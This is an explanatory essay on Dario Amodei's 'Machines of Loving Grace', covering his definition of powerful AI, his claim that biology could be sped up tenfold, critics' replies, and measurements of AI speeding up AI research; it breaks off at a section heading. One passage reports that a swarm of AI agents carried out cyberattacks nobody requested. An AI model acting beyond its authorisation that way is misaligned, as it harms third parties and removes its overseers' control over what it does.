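# Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace": its purpose, its definition of powerful AI and its central claim

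## Why the head of a risk-focused company wrote about AI's benefits

*Machines of Loving Grace* is an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, about what the world could look like if advanced AI arrives and everything goes right. Its central claim is that "powerful AI" could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. Amodei uses the term to mean, roughly, a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and can run in millions of copies. The essay covers biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning.

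Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and worked in neuroscience before moving to AI, first at the Chinese search company Baidu and then at Google. In 2016 he joined OpenAI, where he led work on safety and later the team behind GPT-3, an early large language model. Such a model learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, answer questions and produce code. At the end of 2020 he left with his sister Daniela and five close colleagues to found Anthropic. He told Fortune (2023) that at OpenAI the group had believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without end, and that scaling them up was not enough alone.

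By 2024 Anthropic had a reputation for sober talk about danger. A month after the essay appeared, Amodei attacked the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's view that AI needs no regulation because it is "just math" (Hays, 2024, *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*). Positions like this had earned him the label "doomer", slang for someone who expects AI to end in disaster. He rejects the label in the essay's first paragraph. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* quotes him describing himself as "one of the most bullish" people about how fast AI will improve, and for him the worry and the optimism have the same root.

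### Reasons for silence, and a reason to write

Amodei opens the essay by explaining why he and Anthropic had said so little about AI's benefits and would probably keep talking mostly about its risks. The first of his four reasons is leverage. He argues that market forces drive AI development and will bring many of its benefits almost inevitably, whereas the risks are not predetermined and human action can greatly change their likelihood, so working on the risks makes more difference.

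Amodei also wanted to avoid looking like a propagandist. A company that praises its own technology can seem to be distracting from the harm, and he thinks too much "talking your book", traders' slang for promoting what one already owns, is bad for the soul. Grandiosity troubles him too. Some company leaders describe the world after AGI (artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI with broad human-level ability, and a term he dislikes) as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He thinks it is dangerous to see practical goals in religious terms, or to imagine that companies shape the world by themselves. Finally, he wanted to avoid the "sci-fi" baggage of uploaded minds, space exploration and cyberpunk. He writes that the technologies may well be possible, but he objects to the tone, which carries unstated assumptions about which future is desirable and puts most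 people off.

He wrote the essay anyway because he thinks fear does not motivate people enough. People also need something to work toward, so he wanted to describe an outcome good enough for everyone that they would set aside their quarrels to reach it. He cares about the risks largely because they could prevent that outcome. In a later interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that Anthropic often explains AI's benefits better than the self-described optimists do, and that because the good world is so good, he feels obliged to warn about what could prevent it.

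Amodei hedges heavily, calling the essay's contents guesses that he hopes are educated. He says he included so much detail because a concrete picture advances discussion more than a cautious, abstract one. He claims professional experience in biology and neuroscience but only an informed amateur's knowledge of economic development. He suggests that a group of specialists should write a better version and treat his as a "starting prompt", the text a user gives a language model to begin its work.

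Footnote 2 of *Machines of Loving Grace* addresses the minority of readers who would find its predictions rather tame. Amodei tells them to "touch grass", internet slang for rejoining ordinary life, and adds that "tame is good from a societal perspective", since the pace he describes is probably near the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence. The remark annoyed some of these readers. On LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated radical AI futures, one commenter estimated that at least a fifth of Anthropic's first 150 or so employees held the views Amodei was mocking, and suspected him of signalling that he sided with serious people. An Anthropic employee replied that Amodei was scolding only those who find the essay's contents tame, and that humanity probably does not want things to go much faster. The employee also gave a 30 to 40% chance of far stranger developments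 within the essay's 5-to-10-year period, such as nanotechnology or structures that capture a star's entire energy output.

### The leverage argument

The case for concentrating on risk assumes that market forces will mostly deliver AI's benefits without special effort, and that effort can reduce the risks. Amodei qualifies the first assumption himself, writing that "many (not all)" of the benefits seem inevitable. The exceptions are large. Drug companies have good reason to develop treatments for patients in rich countries who will pay for them, but much less reason to develop them for people who cannot pay, and markets do not supply peace or good government. The benefits in at least two of the essay's five areas therefore depend partly or wholly on something other than the market.

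Medicine supports Amodei's argument better, but not fully. Among the things that will slow progress, he lists legal requirements on clinical trials, people's reluctance to change their habits and the behaviour of governments. People can change all of these, partly through public argument. John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, made a similar point in an August 2025 podcast, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He asked whether, if AI could raise annual economic growth to 10%, the big risk wasn't that clumsy regulation would slow it down and people would miss out on the gains. Amodei replied that members of his family had died of diseases that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he understood the stakes. But if a delay of a few years means more people die, then work to bring the benefits forward has leverage too.

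The assumption about risk also looks weaker now. In June 2026 Amodei complained that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses", his phrase for powerful AI running at scale. Warnings achieve less when the institutions that must act on them move so slowly. Still, a developer can change how it trains, tests and releases its own models without waiting for Congress, and slightly reducing the chance of catastrophe may be worth more than greatly speeding up a cure that is coming anyway.

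A narrower version of the argument seems sound. Many firms are racing to build useful AI, so one more firm's extra effort probably makes more difference to safety than to benefits. But that argument is about where to put work, and it gives Amodei no reason to avoid describing a good future. Markets pay for drugs but do not obviously pay for careful descriptions of a good society. A LessWrong commenter who thought Amodei had overstated the physical limits on AI still praised the essay for this reason, calling positive stories about AI a "seriously undersupplied public good".

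### Was it a sales pitch?

The most common criticism in 2024 was that the essay was aimed at investors. The Verge's *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI will lead to a utopia* (2024) linked it to reports that Anthropic was seeking funds at a $40 billion valuation, and called it "a pitch for investors". The article also noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had published his own vision of prosperity, "The Intelligence Age", shortly before his company raised $6.6 billion. Quartz made the same connection. In a newsletter post also titled *Machines of Loving Grace*, written after Amodei had called for AI development to slow down, Davis (2026) recalled a variant of the charge, that the essay had been meant to soothe investors who disliked Anthropic's reputation as "the AI hand-wringer".

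A LessWrong commenter made a more careful accusation, that Amodei had filtered his beliefs rather than stated false ones, publishing those that would help build a positive story about AI. The commenter said that the word "extinction" appeared nowhere on Anthropic's website or Amodei's own, and clearly doubted that he would write an equally thorough and readable account of the existential threats.

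As evidence on the other side, another participant pointed to Amodei's 2023 written testimony to the US Senate, which treated existential risk as a serious possibility, and to his signature on a public statement about extinction risk from AI. Fast Company's *Smart look at our AI Future by Anthropic CEO, Dario Amodei* found him more concrete than either the doomers or the industry's "showmen". Fifteen months after the essay, Amodei (2026) published a follow-up, *The Adolescence of Technology*. It presents the 2024 essay as the dream of a civilisation that has reached adulthood, and the new one as an attempt to face the "rite of passage" on the way there. He reuses his definition of powerful AI word for word. He opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Like the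 first essay, the new one lists faults to avoid, starting with "doomerism", in which he includes thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way.

Amodei's later essay on AI's risks, "The Adolescence of Technology", is longer than his essay on the benefits, at 20,000 words by Kahn's count (2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged it "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work". The charge that Amodei was filtering what he told readers was reasonable in October 2024. It is much weaker now, although people who read only the first essay went more than a year without his account of the risks.

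His behaviour in private is consistent with this. *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (The Information, 2026) describes a meeting with investors and advisers earlier that year, when public opinion of AI was very poor. One director proposed a charm offensive like those Microsoft and Facebook had run in their boom years, emphasising fields such as drug discovery. Amodei refused, saying that others had done that in the past but "the stakes here are more existential." During the football World Cup that summer, Anthropic instead ran a television commercial that opened on dark images, including a row of tombstones, and urged viewers to ask "hard questions" about AI. The full article, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) translated as *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面*, also mentions a fund manager who wished Amodei would stop frightening everybody, and an investor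 who had listed doubt that Amodei cared about making money at all as an unusual risk of the deal.

Talking about AI's benefits also serves Anthropic commercially. Amodei was posting about cures in late August 2026, according to The News International's *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) reported that cures also featured in a November video for investors ahead of the company's stock market listing. In a clip that Reece (2026) quoted that month in *Disease relics*, Amodei says that the company that "gets the risks right" will also have society's "license to operate" and to build the benefits, which makes caution part of the commercial case too. Reece called this argument the most compelling justification of Anthropic's approach so far, but feared that too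 much gloom would leave people trusting no AI company.

Kate Aronoff drew a harsher conclusion in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God*, a June 2026 New Republic article about his proposals for regulation. Aronoff argued that he is a chief executive like any other and wants to write his own rules. Amodei plainly has an interest in being believed about both the danger and the cures, which is a reason to check his claims carefully but doesn't settle whether they are true. His refusal of the campaign is better evidence about his sincerity than the timing of a funding round, because he had something to lose by refusing.

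### Religious language and "biological freedom"

Amodei warns against prophets, which makes his title an odd choice. In *Machina Deus*, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger saw a "deep longing for a submission to gods" in the essay, despite its numbers and footnotes. He asked Anthropic's model, Claude, whom it most associated with the words "loving grace", and it answered Jesus Christ. The essay also ends with a phrase about "transcendent beauty", shortly after a passage on Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machine minds run a civilisation where humans flourish. Wenger's practical worry is that people who wait for machines to rescue them may give up responsibility for their own problems, and that it may be impossible to dismiss gods once we have summoned them.

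The best reply is that the disclaimer is narrower than Wenger supposes. Amodei objects to company leaders who cast themselves as saviours, and in the sentence after "transcendent beauty" he gives people only "some small role" in making the vision real. He also spends much of the essay on things that intelligence cannot speed up, which makes the AI he describes seem less like a god. But he chose the title and the ending, and they do sound like scripture.

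Amodei writes in the essay that AI-accelerated biology could put weight, appearance, reproduction and other biological processes fully under people's control, which he calls "biological freedom". In *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap*, Émile Torres (2026), a philosopher and long-standing critic of the AI industry, argues that this is a less strange-sounding name for "morphological freedom", the right to remake one's own body. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, have long claimed this right. Torres believes that talk of curing disease is marketing and that the real aim is to replace the human condition with a posthuman one.

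Torres is right about the resemblance. Davis, who is far less hostile, also described the essay's outlook as "a soft transhumanism". Amodei had even announced his method in advance, since his complaint about "sci-fi" baggage was about how such futures sound and left open whether they would come. Torres's inference from this to a hidden plan is much weaker. The passage on biological freedom is in a public essay under Amodei's name, and it describes individuals choosing "what they want to become". A person could want that freedom for everyone and still expect most people to use it to lose weight or have a healthy child. Torres would need evidence that Amodei wants humanity replaced, and the passage does not provide it.

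## The October 2024 argument: what powerful AI is and how far it could speed up science

The forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* is conditional. Amodei describes a kind of AI system, assumes that someone builds it, and asks what would happen over the following 5 to 10 years. He says that it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, but he makes no real case that it will arrive. His definition of powerful AI matters because the 5 to 10 years begin when a system meets it. If that happened in 2035, the predictions would be due between 2040 and 2045.

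### The six properties

Amodei has in mind something probably similar in form to today's language models, though it might have a different design or combine several models. It has six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
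2. It has every interface available to a person working remotely: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, all with more skill than the most capable humans.
3. It can work by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a smart employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design new ones for its own use.
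5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work independently on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

His summary, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", depends heavily on the number of copies. A single system with the other properties would be a remarkable colleague, but it could not pursue hundreds of research projects at once, as the biology argument requires. In an interview soon after the essay appeared, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said developers already ran thousands or tens of thousands of copies of a model. He expected computing clusters to be large enough to run millions within two or three years, whether or not the models had become capable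 enough to meet his definition.

The speed figure is based on the AI models of 2024. In a footnote, Amodei estimates that they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. Larger models tend to be slower and better chips make them faster, and he thought these effects had roughly cancelled out. At two seconds a page, a 300-page book takes ten minutes. By June 2026, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), language models could read several books in seconds. But faster reading does not help a copy that is waiting for cells to grow, and Amodei allows that the physical world or slow software may limit the system's speed.

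By "intelligence" he means a general ability to solve problems in many fields, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He leaves open whether this is one underlying ability or a collection of separate ones. If the abilities are separate, his threshold is less useful, because AI could pass the Nobel test in mathematics years before passing it in biology, and people could reasonably disagree about when the period covered by his predictions had begun.

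Amodei avoids the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and full of hype. He uses "powerful AI" instead, and offers "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" as another alternative. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he drew a comparison with 1995, when computers were steadily getting faster. People could have correctly predicted that "supercomputers" would one day sequence the genome, but there was no clear point at which computers became supercomputers. He sees AI progress as a similarly smooth curve. His own threshold for powerful AI is therefore somewhat artificial too, although its six listed properties are easier to check than a single vague word.

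### Two extremes

Amodei rejects the idea of a "singularity", in which superior intelligence builds on itself and transforms the world within seconds or days. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he caricatured the argument for it as writing down a simple equation in which AI builds better AI, solving it, and concluding that every possible technology will exist five days after AI overtakes humans. He thinks this neglects how long it takes to make hardware and run experiments. He also did computational modelling as a biologist, and believes that some living systems are so complex that running an experiment will always work better than predicting the result.

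He finds it equally implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little because a shortage of data or the slowness of society already limits progress. In the essay, he credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matthew Yglesias with raising this as a serious concern, though he doubts that either fully believes it. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that in some ways he had more sympathy for this side. Computers and the internet had raised productivity less than people expected, and phones and medicines still reach the poorest places slowly. But he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress, especially if they could act as well as analyse.

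His experience of selling AI to companies and governments also inclines him towards a moderate estimate of the pace of change. He says a few people in an organisation understand the technology early, and fear of competitors eventually pushes the rest to act. He therefore expects change to take something like 5 or 10 years, rather than 5 or 10 hours or 50 or 100 years, and calls this "just an instinct". His experience is evidence of how quickly organisations adopt existing tools, but not of how quickly laboratories can make discoveries, so his claims about the speed of discovery depend on the rest of the essay.

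### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists use "marginal returns" for the extra output from adding a little more of one input, such as labour or land, while the others stay fixed. Amodei gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots achieves little. He proposes treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. Once intelligence is plentiful, something else limits progress. He lists five candidates, and for most of them he suggests how intelligence might loosen the limit in the long run.

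| Limiting factor | Example from the essay | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals live at a fixed pace, so experiments on them take time | Methods that learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little data to choose between them | Building a bigger particle accelerator sooner |
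| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict far ahead how three bodies will move under each other's gravity | No general solution |
| Constraints from humans | The law sets requirements for clinical trials | Improving the trial system, or making trials cheaper and less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing can travel faster than light | None |

Intrinsic complexity is the least obvious of these. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so huge gains in computing power extend a forecast only slightly. If an error doubles every day, for instance, a measurement a thousand times more accurate extends useful prediction by only about ten days. Amodei expects even extremely powerful AI to face this limit.

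The human constraints are different because an AI could ignore some of them. Amodei assumes that an "aligned" AI, one that behaves as people intend, would not want to break laws or harm anyone. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a small group of developers has no right to decide what is best for everybody, and that the technology needs democratic legitimacy. He therefore forecasts slower progress partly because he prefers it to an AI overriding these constraints. He also thinks the constraints can do a lot of harm, and says that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.

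Amodei expects intelligence to be "heavily bottlenecked" in the short run but to get around most obstacles over time, except for the laws of physics. How much happens in 5 to 10 years depends on how quickly AI gets around the other obstacles.

The economists Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025) take up the idea in *Transformative AI and Firms*. They add intelligence, *I*, to the standard formula for a firm's output: *Y = A(I) × F(K, L, I)*, where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. Intelligence appears twice because it can do work directly, as labour does, and can also raise *A*, the efficiency with which the firm uses all its inputs. They also consider the extreme case in which the marginal return to intelligence approaches zero, as does the price firms would pay for more of it.

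The most exact treatment is by Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. Jones divides research into many tasks, some for people and some for machines, and combines them like this:

rate of progress ∝ (average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ), with θ < 0

Here *r* is the output of each task, and θ sets how much a slow task holds up the others. If θ is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, an average that one slow task drags down sharply. As θ approaches minus infinity, the slowest task alone determines the result, as in the example of the air force with no spare planes.

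Jones then derives a measure of the marginal return to machine intelligence. If machines become 1% more productive at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up in the short run by *s*%, where *s* is the machines' share of the research budget. That share cannot exceed 100%. It falls as machines improve at their existing tasks, because those tasks become cheaper and more of the budget goes to people doing the rest. The share rises when machines take over more tasks.

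If θ is −1 and machines do half of all research tasks perfectly and at no cost, then by Jones's formula progress would be four times as fast as when people did everything on the same budget. Smarter machines could not increase it further. If the machines did nine-tenths of the tasks, the limit would be 100 times as fast.

### The argument about biology

In biology, Amodei sees the main obstacles as poor data, the pace of living things and intrinsic complexity. When he collected data on proteins as a researcher, the measurements left out a lot, such as which cells the proteins came from and where in the cell they had been. He imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new ways of measuring. Many biologists conclude that AI can analyse their data but not improve it, which he calls the most common misconception about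 his view. In Jones's terms, he expects AI to take over nearly all of the tasks, which is when the gains become large.

His argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. About one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and most of the rest of biology and medicine follows from these discoveries.
2. Their number depends mainly on talent, so many more creative researchers could make them at ten times the present rate or faster.
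3. Many of them, perhaps most, do not depend on each other, so researchers can pursue them at the same time.
4. Powerful AI would supply the equivalent of those extra researchers.
5. Therefore powerful AI could raise the rate of major discoveries at least tenfold.

Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, CRISPR (which edits genes) and CAR-T therapy (which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack a disease). One good tool can advance hundreds of other projects, which is why he thinks a few discoveries matter so much. His figures of one such discovery a year and more than half of progress in biology are rough estimates.

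Amodei gives three reasons for the premise about talent. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than a long random search. Successful projects are often scrappy or began as afterthoughts, so large budgets do not explain them. Many discoveries could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

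CRISPR is his best example, since for much of that time scientists seem to have lacked an idea. He also mentions the inventor of mRNA vaccines, whose work went for years without proper support from other scientists. In that case the idea already existed, so greater intelligence would have helped only if the people deciding what to support had it, or if the inventor could have managed without them.

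Amodei also points to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than decades of careful physical modelling did. It won its creators a Nobel Prize in 2024. He calls it a proof of principle but admits that both the tool and the problem are narrow.

At one major discovery a year, biologists make 50 in 50 years and 100 in a century. At ten a year, those totals would take 5 and 10 years. The low ends of the two ranges must be paired with each other, and so must the high ends, because 50 years of progress in 10 would be a fivefold acceleration and 100 years in 5 would be twentyfold.

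This calculation depends on the second half of the first premise, that the rest of biology follows from the big discoveries. If those discoveries drove only half of progress, AI made them ten times as frequent, and the other half continued at its old pace, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years' worth of progress, which is near the bottom of Amodei's range of 50 to 100 years and would take the full decade.

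### Clinical trials

Discoveries also have to become treatments, and human trials often take years. Amodei accepts that bureaucracy is partly responsible, but he thinks much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth using. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with five times the effect needs about one twenty-fifth as many patients.

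The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked very well, and by Amodei's count regulators approved them in nine months, though he thinks two months would arguably have been enough. For the drugs he expects from powerful AI, he assumes "a few tries", each taking about a year from start to finish. Three consecutive tries would take about three years, which fits within 5 to 10 years with time to spare.

Drugs against ageing fit this plan less well, because ageing takes decades and even a drug with a strong effect would take a long time to test. Amodei hopes that researchers will find reliable biomarkers, measurable signs in the body of how fast someone is ageing, so that they can judge a treatment without waiting a lifetime. He also hopes that better animal and cell models will reduce the number of human trials. Both depend on discoveries that researchers would have to make early.

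### Why not a century in one year?

Amodei says he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average speed. The reason is what he calls serial dependence, meaning that some work cannot begin until other work has finished.

Suppose, in an example not from the essay, that a discovery requires four one-year experiments, and that researchers must see the result of each before they can design the next. If AI runs 500 such projects at once, there are no discoveries until the end of the fourth year, when there are 500. A second batch would bring the total to 1,000 after eight years. More copies of the AI would make each batch larger, but the first would still take four years.

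A smarter AI might need fewer experiments, because it would choose them better and learn more from each. If two one-year rounds were enough, the first batch of discoveries would arrive after two years. But Amodei believes that some number of rounds is "irreducible", because some things can be learned only by experiment. He does not estimate that number, although the forecast depends on it. If the most important discoveries needed a dozen one-year rounds, none of them would arrive within the forecast period.

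### What the "compressed 21st century" covers

Amodei calls the result the "compressed 21st century". Within a few years of powerful AI, people would make all the progress in biology and medicine that human biologists would have made without it in the whole century. When he wrote, 76 years of the century remained, which fits his range of 50 to 100 years. The claim is about inventing treatments. He deals separately with whether everyone would get them, though he notes that new medicines usually come into use once they exist.

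He also lists what such a century might contain, though he says he used no rigorous method to compile the list. It includes reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, effective cures for most genetic disease, prevention of Alzheimer's, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He thinks cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more.

Several of these guesses extend existing trends, sometimes further than the trends support. Amodei writes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would fall by 87% in a century, which supports his statement that humans are on course to eliminate most cancer, but a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. He also notes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, so another doubling would bring it to 150. He concedes that the earlier gain came mostly from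 preventing early deaths and that slowing ageing would require quite different treatments, but he still trusts the trend. He adds that researchers might double the human lifespan within the period without yet knowing it.

Amodei is less confident about areas where human obstacles matter more. He applies much the same reasoning to neuroscience, and expects AI-accelerated research to cure or prevent most mental illness in the same 5 to 10 years. He is less sure about economic development, where human constraints and intrinsic complexity are both major obstacles. He guesses perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries in that time, but he describes 20% annual growth in the developing world as a "dream scenario" that would not happen by default. On peace and governance, he sees "no strong reason" to think AI inherently favours democracy. It can help either side in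 a conflict, and it seems likely to make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He considers the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and says people would have to fight for it.

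## Objections to the argument and the replies to them

### Slow experiments and poor measurements

Amodei's tenfold estimate assumes that a shortage of talent is the main limit on the number of major discoveries in biology. Niko McCarty, a founding editor of Asimov Press, disagreed in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response published on 1 November 2024. McCarty argued that many of the things slowing biology are "biophysical, rather than computational", and focused on the speed of experiments and the complexity of cells.

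Nearly all experiments in molecular biology require researchers to copy DNA and insert it into living cells, which takes up to a week. *E. coli*, the bacterium that often does the copying, divides about every 20 minutes at best, and human cells divide about once a day. McCarty suggests ways to speed this up, such as switching to *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes. The United States has more than 500,000 life scientists, so making a common method 10% faster could save millions of hours a year.

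Cost also limits how many ideas researchers can test. The price of reading a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. The price of writing DNA fell from about $20 per chemical letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but it has not fallen since 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs a gene of 3,000 letters, so each new design costs about $300 before anyone can test it. This cost matters more as AI designs more proteins. McCarty thinks another hundredfold fall in the price would be one of the best ways to speed up experiments.

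Biology's complexity is harder to overcome. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, yet biologists do not know what hundreds of its genes do and cannot reliably predict whether a plant gene inserted into it will produce a working protein. When scientists deleted an important gene called *Akt1* from mice, about 40% of the mice died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal. Most measurement methods capture a cell at a single moment and miss how it changes.

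Amodei's essay already names slow experiments, poor data and complexity as the main obstacles, and McCarty acknowledges that they agree on this, but they differ over what has to come first. Amodei expects AI to work as a biologist and invent the missing tools itself. McCarty doubts that biology has enough good data to train such an AI to its full potential, and thinks that tools like CRISPR come from a deeper understanding of cells. In a footnote, Amodei quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who said that science depends on "new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, probably in that order". The quote supports Amodei's emphasis on tools, but Brenner puts ideas last, which is awkward for a forecast based on many more brilliant researchers.

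A week's wait is a limited problem for the forecast, because a laboratory could fit about 250 one-week rounds into five years and many laboratories could work at once. Diseases that develop over decades, such as Alzheimer's, are a more serious problem, and so is the shortage of skilled hands. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, the chief executive of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose London laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. A robot would have had to notice an unexpected oily residue to catch this, so Rodriques expects people to stay "significantly in the loop".

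This objection casts doubt on automating laboratories, but not necessarily on the tenfold speedup, because powerful AI could also direct human assistants, who might spot the residue. The number of trained assistants would then limit how many projects could run at once, even if millions of copies of the AI were planning them. To reach the tenfold figure, AI would have to choose much better experiments, because it could not run many more.

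McCarty leaves clinical trials, animal testing and human disease for others to discuss, saying only that trials would be well worth their cost if AI could identify useful drugs. McCarty therefore does not challenge Amodei's assumption that drugs will need just a few one-year attempts, although this assumption matters more to Amodei's timetable than the speed of bacteria does.

McCarty is also optimistic about the century, partly because of E11 Bio, a non-profit that hopes to map every connection in a mouse's brain for under $100 million. An earlier estimate was $10 billion. McCarty thinks people could remove the bottlenecks without AI, but probably faster with it. If McCarty is right about the order of events, researchers may spend the first years after powerful AI arrives building tools and collecting data, and most treatments would come late in Amodei's 5-to-10-year period or after it.

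### AI that builds better AI

Some readers thought the forecast was too cautious. One LessWrong commenter complained that Amodei seemed to imagine a million AIs staying slightly smarter than the smartest humans for 5 to 10 years, when they could become radically smarter, faster and more numerous. The commenter saw no argument for progress stopping near the level of top humans, and expected energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if AI beat the best experts in 2027 and those in charge went as fast as possible.

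Amodei addressed self-improvement in footnote 10. He wrote that powerful AI would probably help create even more powerful AI, but that the effect would be "smaller than you might imagine" because of diminishing returns to intelligence. He expected AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but thought other factors would eventually limit what it could achieve.

The footnote did not satisfy the LessWrong critics. One asked how anybody could be confident that these limits were unavoidable when AI would do many times more intellectual work than civilisation had ever done on any topic. Another thought that human-like robots alone could make experiments at least ten times faster than working through people. These replies show that Amodei's limits might be overcome, but they offer little evidence that this would happen within a decade.

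The footnote also leaves a bigger gap, because returns to intelligence could diminish quickly in medicine and slowly in AI research. Slow cell processes and clinical trials hold back medicine but hardly affect AI research, where experiments run on computers. Historical evidence weakly supports this difference. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, cite studies which found that research productivity was falling in many fields, while patents in computers and electronics had become more innovative since the 1980s.

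Amodei has since become much more concerned about self-improvement. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, though AI could not yet develop its own successor unaided. In a public risk report that August, the company said the speed-up from AI was large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that a private version of that report put the central estimate just below twofold and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher.

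A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked AI companies to slow down for two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed that every leading company let outside evaluators work inside it, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators.

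Amodei has not withdrawn footnote 10, and his dates for medicine have barely changed. In 2024 he wrote that, on an aggressive timeline, the advances on his medical list could arrive in 7 to 12 years, between 2031 and 2036. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, which is the same period. He now thinks AI is improving much faster, but he does not appear to think the cures will come sooner as a result. That fits the footnote's claim that other factors limit science outside AI.

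The best outside evidence on AI research itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) explained in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if it includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

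METR also saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But a calculation by Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, suggests that returns are diminishing to some extent. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working for progress to double:

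1. AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power does not grow any faster, researchers must work faster by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
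3. The easiest ideas go first, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough guess is a tenfold speed-up, close to the twelvefold one that Anthropic staff informally reported.

On these assumptions, making researchers ten times faster only doubles the pace of progress. The acceleration could still continue despite this diminishing return, because better AI can speed up the researchers again. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year.

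If the rule in the second step applies to biology, the tenfold estimate would be demanding but possible. If laboratory capacity stayed the same, ten times the progress would take 100 times the research labour, which millions of fast copies of an AI model might supply. However, the rule assumes no limit on how much progress extra labour can produce, and some economists think there is one.

### When physical capacity sets the limit

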